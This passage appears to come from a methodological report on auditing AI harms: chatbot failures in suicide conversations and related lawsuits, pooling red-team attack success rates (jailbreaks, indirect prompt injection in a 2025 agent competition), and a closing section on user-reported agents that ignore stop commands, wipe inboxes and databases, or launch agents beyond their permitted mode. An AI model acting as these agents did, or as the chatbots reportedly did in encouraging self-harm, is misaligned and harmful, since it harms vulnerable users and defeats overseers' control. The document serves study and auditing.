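No public source counts the relevant conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18% of its users are American, which gives 25 million. ChatGPT received roughly three-quarters of the web traffic to the main chatbots, so the American total for all chatbots was about 34 million. The same steps give 243 million for December 2025. Multiplying these totals by OpenAI's 0.15% gives about 50,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. The weekly figures add up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in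 2025.

The harm estimate uses the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It puts that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the launch of GPT-5, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated that model.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
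| Conversations with undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The total rose while the rate fell, so the class is "mitigating". To show how firm that is, Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 for harm means that the true number probably lies between half and double the estimate. For exposure they use 1.5. A computer draws random values from these ranges many times and calculates the change in the rate for each draw:

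**change in rate = ln(harm in 2025 ÷ harm in 2024) − ln(exposure in 2025 ÷ exposure in 2024)**

The central estimates give 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59, where a negative number means the rate fell. By their formulas, the rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. They treat conflicting draws as a sign of ignorance, so they subtract 14 from 82 and divide only the remaining 68% among the classes. Their published weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore more conservative than the plain probability of about 82% that the rate fell.

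The weights depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which the analyst chooses by judgement. Mengesha and colleagues also classified crashes of automated vehicles, where reports per mile fell by almost the same proportion, to 0.58 of the earlier rate. The weight for mitigating is 91% in that case, because they trusted the official crash filings enough to use a factor of only 1.1 for harm. A factor that small allows very little for the effect of NHTSA's June 2025 change to its reporting rules.

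### Which assumptions carry the result

The 0.15% figure looks like the weakest input. OpenAI estimated it for ChatGPT users in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to users of every chatbot from January 2024 onwards. The figure covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while they were asking about anyone seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. For example, if 0.10% of users really show such signs, and the detection system catches nine-tenths of them but wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users, the measured rate will be 0.15%. If it wrongly flags twelve in 10,000, the measured rate will be 0.21%.

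But the estimated share doesn't affect the fall in the rate of undesired responses. If the true share were 0.3%, there would be twice as many relevant conversations and undesired responses in both years, and the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. The share could affect the exposure trend if it changed over time, but it would have to have been three times as high in 2024 as in 2025 to cancel out the growth in use.

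The fall comes entirely from the error rates of 60%, 20% and 8%. OpenAI picks test conversations that are especially likely to make its models fail, and cautions that these rates don't represent average traffic. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. If the models consistently failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same.

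The way OpenAI measured its improvement casts more doubt on the trend. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, and its own automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 at 91% and the previous version at 77%. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI also compared the updated model with GPT-4o, the older model whose failures the 60% represents. They found 52% fewer undesired answers, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. The clinicians' figure is also uncertain, because they too were grading hard conversations and agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, but it compares the right two models and is based on human grading.

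OpenAI also reports that undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% compared with the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025. The figure therefore supports the assumed drop from 20% to 8% in October, but it isn't evidence about the larger drop from 60% to 20% in August.

The table below replaces the 87% improvement with the clinicians' 52% and keeps every other input the same. A 52% improvement lowers the undesired share from 60% to 29%. The middle row applies the improvement from August onward, which is a generous assumption because OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October.

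| Assumed improvement | Undesired share, 2025 | Undesired total, 2025 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 33% | 4.0 million | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| 52%, from August | 43% | 5.1 million | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 52%, from October | 49% | 5.8 million | 18% | 72% | 10% |

The central estimate still falls, but "unclassifiable" becomes the class with the most weight. The result is similar if the original ratios are right for ChatGPT but other companies' chatbots, which had roughly a third of the market in 2025, didn't improve at all. Some ChatGPT users also kept using GPT-4o after it stopped being the default, though OpenAI says it began sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

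Comparing calendar years also hides a rise and fall within 2025. With the original inputs, the number of undesired responses rises from about 130,000 in January 2024 to more than 600,000 in July 2025, then drops back to about 130,000 by December. If the ratios are right, the headline that total harm is rising was already out of date when the year ended. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

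A more serious gap is that the estimate gives a conversation of five messages the same chance of going wrong as one of five thousand. In many of the cases that reached the news, someone had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its models can give answers that go against its safeguards, and describes work to keep those safeguards reliable in long conversations. The company later reported over 95% reliability for its latest models on a set of long test conversations. If 1% of relevant conversations were very long and every one of them went wrong, the overall rate for 2025 would rise only from 33% to 34%. The average could therefore improve year after year even if the people at greatest risk were no safer.

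### The Raine case

Adam Raine's parents, Matt and Maria, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. They released logs of his chats and claimed that the chatbot had validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to *From murders to suicides*, Hindustan Times' overview of the lawsuits against OpenAI. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defendants' side, adds that the parents accuse ChatGPT of failing to disengage.

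OpenAI denies the allegations. In its answer, as quoted by Hindustan Times, it argues that to the extent the death had any "cause", Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" caused or contributed to it. With that wording, OpenAI admits nothing about causation. It could also accept that the logs are genuine and still dispute the claim, because an undesired response might not have affected what Adam did, or OpenAI might not be legally responsible for the effect.

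His case is one of a growing number. In November 2025 lawyers asked for eight suits against OpenAI to proceed together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. The court ordered twelve cases to be coordinated in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

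The court may never rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. It must first decide questions such as whether a chatbot is a product, to which product liability law applies, or a service, as OpenAI describes it in its filings. OpenAI could win on that point even if ChatGPT did contribute. The parties could also settle, as those in an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI did before the court reached the merits. An auditor who wants to know what happened will have to assess the evidence herself.

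### How doctors judge a single case

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug, and they look for several kinds of evidence.

| What doctors ask | What a complete chat log can show |
|---|---|
| Did the harm follow the exposure after a plausible interval? | When each message was sent, and who first raised suicide in the chat |
| Could something else explain it? | Only the troubles that the user mentioned |
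| Was the harm worse at higher doses? | How much the user chatted, and whether his messages grew darker |
| Did it ease when the exposure stopped? | Breaks in use, but rarely how he felt during them |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | Whether his messages changed after he came back |

Timing is the easiest causal test to meet but, for suicide, one of the weakest. If OpenAI's 0.15% is roughly right, more than a million people a week were showing signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats by December 2025. Some people in a group that large would die soon after using ChatGPT even if it had answered all of them well. People may also turn to a chatbot because their condition is getting worse. A log that starts with ordinary homework questions and grows darker over months could therefore reflect harm from the chatbot or a decline that had other causes.

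The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died on 22 April 2026, shows the kind of evidence that would help assess other causes. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his family's account. He had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years before he began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January 2026. The family alleges that it steered him towards nihilism over three months. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. The family says that a police investigation found no history of mental illness, family conflict or instability, and named the long philosophical conversations as a contributing factor.

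If the police did reach that conclusion, it matters more than the timing, because investigators can look for evidence beyond what Mathias typed. But teenagers can hide distress from their families, and the account comes from the plaintiffs. An auditor would want the police file, his school and medical records, and his messages to friends.

The log can give fairly exact measures of exposure, such as messages per day or how often a theme came up. Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. But nobody assigned Mathias that level of exposure, as an experimenter would. A person in greater distress may write more, so heavy use could be an effect of the distress as well as a cause of it.

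After a user dies, nobody can find out whether quitting the chatbot would have helped. Living users can provide some evidence, and three of the eight suits in the November 2025 motion did not claim wrongful death. If someone's delusions faded during a month without the chatbot and returned when he started using it again, that would be much stronger evidence than timing alone, because he would be his own comparison. Doctors sometimes restart a drug deliberately to check for a reaction, but it would be indefensible to do the same with a chatbot that may have made someone suicidal.

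An auditor can re-expose the model, though. If OpenAI has kept the version that Adam used, she could replay his conversation up to a chosen message, collect a hundred replies and count how many were dangerous. Ninety dangerous replies would suggest a reliable defect, and one a rare failure. She could repeat the test on the current version to check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. This would test how the conversation led to the reply, but it wouldn't show how the reply affected Adam.

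### When an anecdote is enough

In *Anecdotes That Provide Definitive Evidence* (2006), the drug-safety researchers Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben argued that a single report can sometimes prove that a drug caused harm, such as when doctors find the drug in the damaged tissue. If a patient's kidney stone is made of the drug, doctors don't need a control group to conclude that the drug caused it.

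A chatbot leaves no such trace in someone who dies by suicide. The closest case against OpenAI involves a different kind of harm, the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who had stopped taking her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote her plan for coming off it and advised her not to tell her doctor. They say that the level of the drug in her body after death was a fifth of the minimum for treatment, and that the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

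If those claims are true, an investigator can check each causal link. The log would contain the plan, the blood level would be consistent with her having followed it, and the cause of death is a known danger for people whose epilepsy is poorly controlled. Some doubt would remain because people who take their medication can die this way too, and she might have stopped without the chatbot's help. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The company had not yet answered the claims in court.

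In the Raine case, an auditor would have to look for a comparable link in the conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that a log showed a user planning to confide in his mother, the chatbot discouraging him, and the user replying that he would keep quiet. That exchange would have a high likelihood ratio in favour of the chatbot's influence. A general tone of agreement would have a ratio closer to one, because a chatbot that agrees with everybody would produce it whether or not it influenced the user.

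### Neither answer contains the other

A verified log from the Raine case would prove that ChatGPT gave a particular response to a boy in danger, and an engineer could use it to find the message at which the safeguards failed. But one log can't establish how many other users got similar responses, or whether the October 2025 update made them rarer. Neither can the number of lawsuits, because only some families will sue.

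The estimate by Mengesha and colleagues can be used to judge whether such responses are becoming rarer. Going by OpenAI's figures, they probably are, though the clinicians' results cast doubt on the size of the improvement. The estimate can't help the Raines establish what happened to Adam. Even an exact count of undesired responses would not show how many deaths they caused. For that, researchers would have to compare deaths among people who got undesired responses with deaths among similar people who got good ones. The same comparison could show whether good responses save lives, which wrongful death suits cannot show and which Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should take into account.

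Many of the individual cases involve very long conversations. To improve the estimate, an auditor should therefore ask OpenAI for the rate of undesired responses in real traffic, broken down by model version and conversation length. Clinicians from outside the company should grade a random sample.

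## Pooling and comparing red-team results

OpenAI picked its test conversations about suicide because its models were likely to fail on them, so easier conversations would have produced lower error rates. Red teams also choose their own tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) surveyed industry practice and published research and found that "red-teaming" still has no settled meaning. An auditor who receives findings from several teams has to work out what each team measured before combining the findings in one dataset.

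### What goes into an attack success rate

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, for which they made a system fail. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as a particular customer's address, and an attempt is one try at getting it. The security firm in the opening example got account details out of a customer-service chatbot in 12 of 50 attempts. Suppose it tried once for each of 50 goals, and a second firm reports success on 45 of its own 50 goals.

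| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Strangers' order histories | Strangers' first names |
| Attackers' effort | An afternoon with known attacks | Two weeks spent refining new ones |
| Attempts per goal | 1 | 20 |
| Version tested | After the June update | Before the June update |
| Judge | A person who checks each leak against real records | A language model that reads only the reply |
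| Success rate | 24% | 90% |

Every row could explain part of the gap. The second firm's judge, for instance, might count a name that the chatbot made up. But the number of attempts could account for the whole gap. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ**

If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts, and a 24% chance becomes 99.6% over 20 attempts. The second firm's 90% might therefore come from a safer chatbot.

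That calculation assumes every goal is equally hard. If attackers achieve one goal in 100 on every attempt and never achieve the others, the average success rate per attempt is also 1%, but the share of goals they achieve stays at 1% however often they try. An auditor therefore can't convert a one-attempt rate into a 100-attempt rate without the results for each goal.

### When two rates can be compared

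*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of red-team success rates meaningful. It treats each success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider population of patients. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival among patients who took a drug with three-year survival among patients who didn't would fail this condition, however large the trial. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its own probability. To meet both conditions, a red team has to define what counts as success, which population of goals it is sampling and what the attackers may do.

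Chouldechova and colleagues found well-known studies that fail the first condition. In one, from 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. On a version of Meta's Llama 2, their own method succeeded for 89% of requests and the rival method for 31%. But they took one answer per request from the rival method, while for their own they collected eight answers under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The rival method built up its attack on each request over 500 steps, so a fairer test could have counted successes among 392 of those intermediate attacks.

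Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 answers to each request under every setting. The chance of success in one attempt stayed at around 20% under all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to work, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance in each attempt becomes a much larger chance of at least one success in 49.

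Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the plain request. An earlier study had given each of 17 methods about 50 attempts per request, but had tried the plain request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each plain request 50 times under a very random sampling setting, 83% of the requests to a small Llama 2 model succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least succeed more often than 50 repetitions of the plain request.

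Measurement validity can fail because the requests aren't harmful. The same earlier study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They judged that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study's success rate of over 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence that those models broke the policy.

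The judge's errors can also make one of two equally safe systems look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example below, in which the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's outputs (the two error rates follow from their other figures).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
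| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Something similar has happened with real models. In one study that they cite, a judge based on fixed rules gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. Using one judge for both systems doesn't solve the problem, because that judge may misread one system's style of refusal more often. The auditor can have people grade a sample of outputs from each system, estimate the judge's error rates separately and correct the measured rate:

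**true rate = (measured rate − false alarms) ÷ (recognised successes − false alarms)**

For system B, that is (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%.

Chouldechova and colleagues present their two conditions as sufficient, and a comparison that doesn't meet them can still be useful if the unfairness favors the system that it finds worse. Suppose an attack method succeeds on 40% of requests against system A with one attempt per request, but on only 10% of the same requests against system B with 392 attempts per request. If the judge is equally reliable for both, A is more vulnerable, since more attempts could only have raised its rate.

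### Errors in the scoring software

The software around a judge can change a score even when the judge is good. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, on ten models. One benchmark's software cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software cut it off before it answered. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. When Berriche and colleagues applied the same settings across the benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

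These benchmarks test knowledge of cybersecurity rather than resistance to attacks, but red teams also use software to collect and score answers. In a red-team test, the line-break error would have made Qwen3.6 look extremely safe, because empty answers contain nothing harmful.

Software for checking benchmarks can be faulty too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether scores on five safety benchmarks stayed stable after superficial changes to the questions. In one test, the software could extract an answer from only 44% of a model's responses and marked the rest wrong. On two benchmarks, a change to the labels of the answer options never reached the questions shown to the model, so the scores would have looked perfectly stable. They introduced another error while fixing the first ones, and caught it only by inspecting the model's detailed outputs. The study was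 small and covered only two models, but it is a good reason to ask a red team for its raw transcripts as well as its totals.

### 1.8 million attacks under common rules

The best opportunity for pooling is a competition in which everyone attacks the same systems under the same rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan AI hosted from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers and were attacked in 44 scenarios, such as one with a medical assistant that had to keep each patient's records from other patients. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and didn't know which model they were attacking. The agents' tools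 were simulated, so successful attacks did no real damage.

Even these data yield three very different success rates, so a developer could correctly quote 3.4% and a critic 100%. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 12.7% per user session, which could include many attempts. It was 100% per type of violation, because every model eventually broke its rules in every way that the organisers had asked for.

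The session rates also depend on how the participant delivered the attack. In a direct attack, the participant typed instructions to the agent. In an indirect attack, the participant hid them in material the agent would read, such as a document.

| Goal | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
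| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | none | 7.0% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Judging by the last column, participants found it easier to extract confidential data than to trigger a prohibited action. If that column averages over sessions, indirect attacks made up about 42% of sessions for confidential data and 36% for prohibited actions. If they had made up 42% of both, the order would reverse, with rates of 17.1% for confidential data and 18.0% for prohibited actions. Chouldechova and colleagues also caution against comparing kinds of harm this way, because red teams rarely make sure that the goals in each category are equally difficult.

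Programs, panels of three language models, or both judged the attempts. Participants could appeal a rejected attack, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody had a reason to appeal a success, so appeals could only raise the number of recorded successes. The organisers later read some of the submissions and found false successes. One participant, who had to make an agent break its rule against using French, got credit for making it repeat "week-end" 100 times.

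The attackers' effort still varied between models. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had had time to practise, which the organisers note may have inflated its success rate. Some prizes rewarded the number of successes, so participants had a reason to reuse any attack that worked. The 62,000 successes therefore represent far fewer independent discoveries.

When the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models, the attacks often worked, and those that had succeeded against more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer shared weaknesses. With small changes, one attack template caused violations in 58% of the target behaviours on one Google model and in 33% on a model from Cohere and one from Meta. The organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. A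 single attack per behaviour succeeded for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and with 10 to 100 attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all behaviours. These percentages apply to attacks that had already worked somewhere, so they are higher than an attacker starting from scratch should expect. Developers have also released many newer models since 2025.

### A partial-pooling model for attacks

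Because weaknesses carry over between models, results for one model are informative about another, which is the situation that partial pooling is designed for. A simple version for competition data would be:

**log-odds of success = overall average + system + scenario + attacker**

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of success. Systems, scenarios and attackers each have their own distribution of effects, centred on zero.

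In this invented example, attackers succeed in 10% of sessions against an average system in an average scenario. The system effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, so about two-thirds of systems have rates between 6% and 15%. Attackers have had many sessions with system X, in scenarios of average difficulty. System Y joined late, and all its sessions used an easy scenario that doubles the attackers' odds of success.

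| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 20 |
| Successes | 200 | 4 |
| Raw rate | 20% | 20% |
| Partial pooling across systems | 19.7% | 13.7% |
| Partial pooling with the scenario effect | 19.7% | 10.5% |

The raw rates are the same, but there is good evidence that X is unusually vulnerable and hardly any that Y is. Most of Y's apparent weakness came from having few sessions and an easy scenario.

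The example ignores which attacker ran each session, so the figure for X looks more precise than it is. Suppose X's 1,000 sessions came from 50 people with 20 sessions each, and the results of any two sessions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,000 sessions then contain about as much information as 208 independent ones.

An auditor could add a term for the red team and use the same model to combine results from several firms. But if one firm tested only system X and another tested only system Y, the auditor couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the systems or the firms. The firms would have to test some of the same systems. The model also can't use a report of a successful attack if the report omits the number of failed attempts.

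### Microsoft's case studies

Microsoft's AI red team presents its findings mostly as individual cases. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations, one of which is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark makes models easy to compare because every model gets the same questions, but it measures only kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. The team starts with the damage a particular product could do and works backwards to how it might happen. The same model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing.

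For each case, the team records the system, the person it is imitating (who need not be an attacker), the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In one case the testers played users in distress, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident. In another, the testers found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated component, through which a specially made file could reach internal systems. The product's developers updated the component and cut off its network access, a repair that depended on details an average over 100 products would leave out.

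According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team that has found a harmful response may still not know how likely the same request is to produce it again, or why it did. The group still uses counts. To look for gender bias, their testers gave an image generator each description 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The group also uses automated tools, partly to estimate how often a failure occurs. Such a count works within a case because the testers hold the request and the system fixed.

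Combining the 100 products into one failure rate would make little sense because Microsoft's red team designed its tests around what each product could do. The team has also looked for harmful content more often over the years, so a rise in such findings could just reflect more searching. The five published case studies are limited as evidence too, because Microsoft chose which ones to publish and left the products unnamed. An outside auditor can learn from them what kinds of failure to look for but can't repeat the tests.

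### A standard form for flaws

A standard report could keep much of the detail of a case and still let an auditor sort and combine cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that builds on work Longpre published with others in 2025. The report covers any "flaw", meaning conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw needn't have harmed anyone, so red-team findings qualify as well as incidents.

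Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person got access to it, but most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. People reporting a flaw first answer whether it has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and their answers determine the later questions. The question about harm is especially useful for a pooled dataset because it separates incidents from findings that exist only in tests.

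The form produces a report that software can read, and the reporter can choose to send it to several developers and databases at once. That should help when an attack works on many companies' models, as many attacks in the competition did. It would also spread copies of the same report, so anyone who merges the databases will need a way to recognise duplicates.

If a report explains how to reproduce a flaw, an auditor can try it 100 times on the current version and get a failure rate based on a known number of attempts. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

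### What a clean test allows

Suppose a red team has fixed every flaw it found, and an auditor then runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so rates up to about 0.3% are compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

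In 100 million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, the auditor would need about three million clean trials. Pooling helps if the trials are alike. Ten firms that each ran 1,000 clean trials on the same version of a system could together claim a limit of 0.03%. If they had tested ten different versions, the combined result would limit only the average rate across those versions, and one of them could be much worse.

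The rule also assumes that the trials represent real use and that the judge never misses a failure. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. The first assumption is harder for a red team to meet, because its attacks may be much tougher than ordinary requests. A clean result can therefore be more reassuring than the rule suggests about the weaknesses the team tested, but it gives no information about weaknesses nobody thought of, however many trials were run.

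### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a test that produces no harmful answers. A language model's answers vary, so a request the model refuses in every trial may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Testers can often calculate it without waiting for the harmful answer, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might write next.

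The riskiest of 100,000 requests is likely to be worse than the riskiest of 1,000. Jones and colleagues calculate the elicitation probability of each test request, take the ten highest, fit a line that relates risk to the number of requests, and extend it to larger numbers. In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability is multiplied by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. The factor is two-thirds in this invented example.

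| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures. The forecast is that 100,000 requests will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 tries.

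Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on that company's models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten.

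Some forecasts must have been very poor. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method relies on ten requests, so it is sensitive to which requests are in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which may differ from the probability of getting any useful harmful answer.

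The method assumes that requests after launch will resemble those in the test and that attackers won't adapt. In the 2025 competition, participants could see immediately whether an attack had worked and refine it, so a forecast from a fixed set of requests would probably have been too optimistic there. The method is better suited to estimating how a system will perform as the number of ordinary users grows. An auditor can check such an estimate after launch by calculating the elicitation probabilities of a random sample of real requests.

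## Users' posts about disobedient AI agents

An auditor who can't sample a company's real traffic can still collect users' posts about failures. The Loss of Control Observatory has collected such posts from X since November 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

The posts mostly concern AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by running commands, editing files or sending email. One agent cleared hundreds of messages from its user's inbox while she repeatedly told it to stop. Google's Gemini reportedly started a second agent with permission to change the code when its own mode allowed it only to plan.

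*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the project's first report, counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in 2026 by late August.

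### From three million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. Their incidents also include disobedience without concealment and concealment without disobedience. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, scores disobedience and concealment separately in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Under the Observatory's broader definition, a "loss of control" can be quite small. In one recent case, an agent removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so that its user could have the place.

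| Step | Who or what decides | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Keywords | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | A cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring from 0 to 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 posts with a score of 5 or more |
| Removing duplicates | Text-matching software, then a review of larger groups | 698 incidents |

The researchers search for posts that mention AI, include an image or a link to a shared chat, and contain either a word associated with scheming, such as "bypass", or a reaction, such as "yikes". Claude then reads and scores each post, including any screenshots. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of misbehaviour, and scheming must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. The researchers instruct Claude to choose the lower score when in doubt and to penalise jokes, advertisements and behaviour that the user provoked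 on purpose. They also remove posts about laboratory experiments.

The credibility check relies mostly on those instructions. The researchers also looked into the background of some incidents, and suggest contacting the people who posted if a use of the data requires more certainty. A language model can flag an implausible screenshot, but it can't distinguish a careful forgery from a genuine screenshot. Links to shared chats are much harder to fake, but when an agent works on a user's own computer, a screenshot is often the only evidence.

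To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more). But 52 posts are far too few to measure rare false alarms. If Claude wrongly gave 0.2% of the pre-screened posts a score of 5 or more, those errors would make up about 370 of the 895. Even if all 52 posts had been irrelevant and Claude had rejected every one, its false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6% by the rule of three. Borderline judgements also matter, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5.

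Removing duplicates makes a large difference, since 112 of the 895 posts were about the same cleared inbox. The review also introduced some double counting. The software had grouped five posts about Replit, a coding tool, and the reviewers split them into five incidents. By their own descriptions, two of those posts concern one deleted database, two concern one wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive acts by several agents. The deleted database seems to be the one *Fortune* wrote about in July 2025, three months before the collection period began. A few extra entries hardly affect a total of 698, but the example shows that a post may appear months after the failure it describes.

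### Can talk stand in for use?

The number of incidents might have grown only because people were talking more about misbehaving AI, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared that growth with the growth in two kinds of post.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
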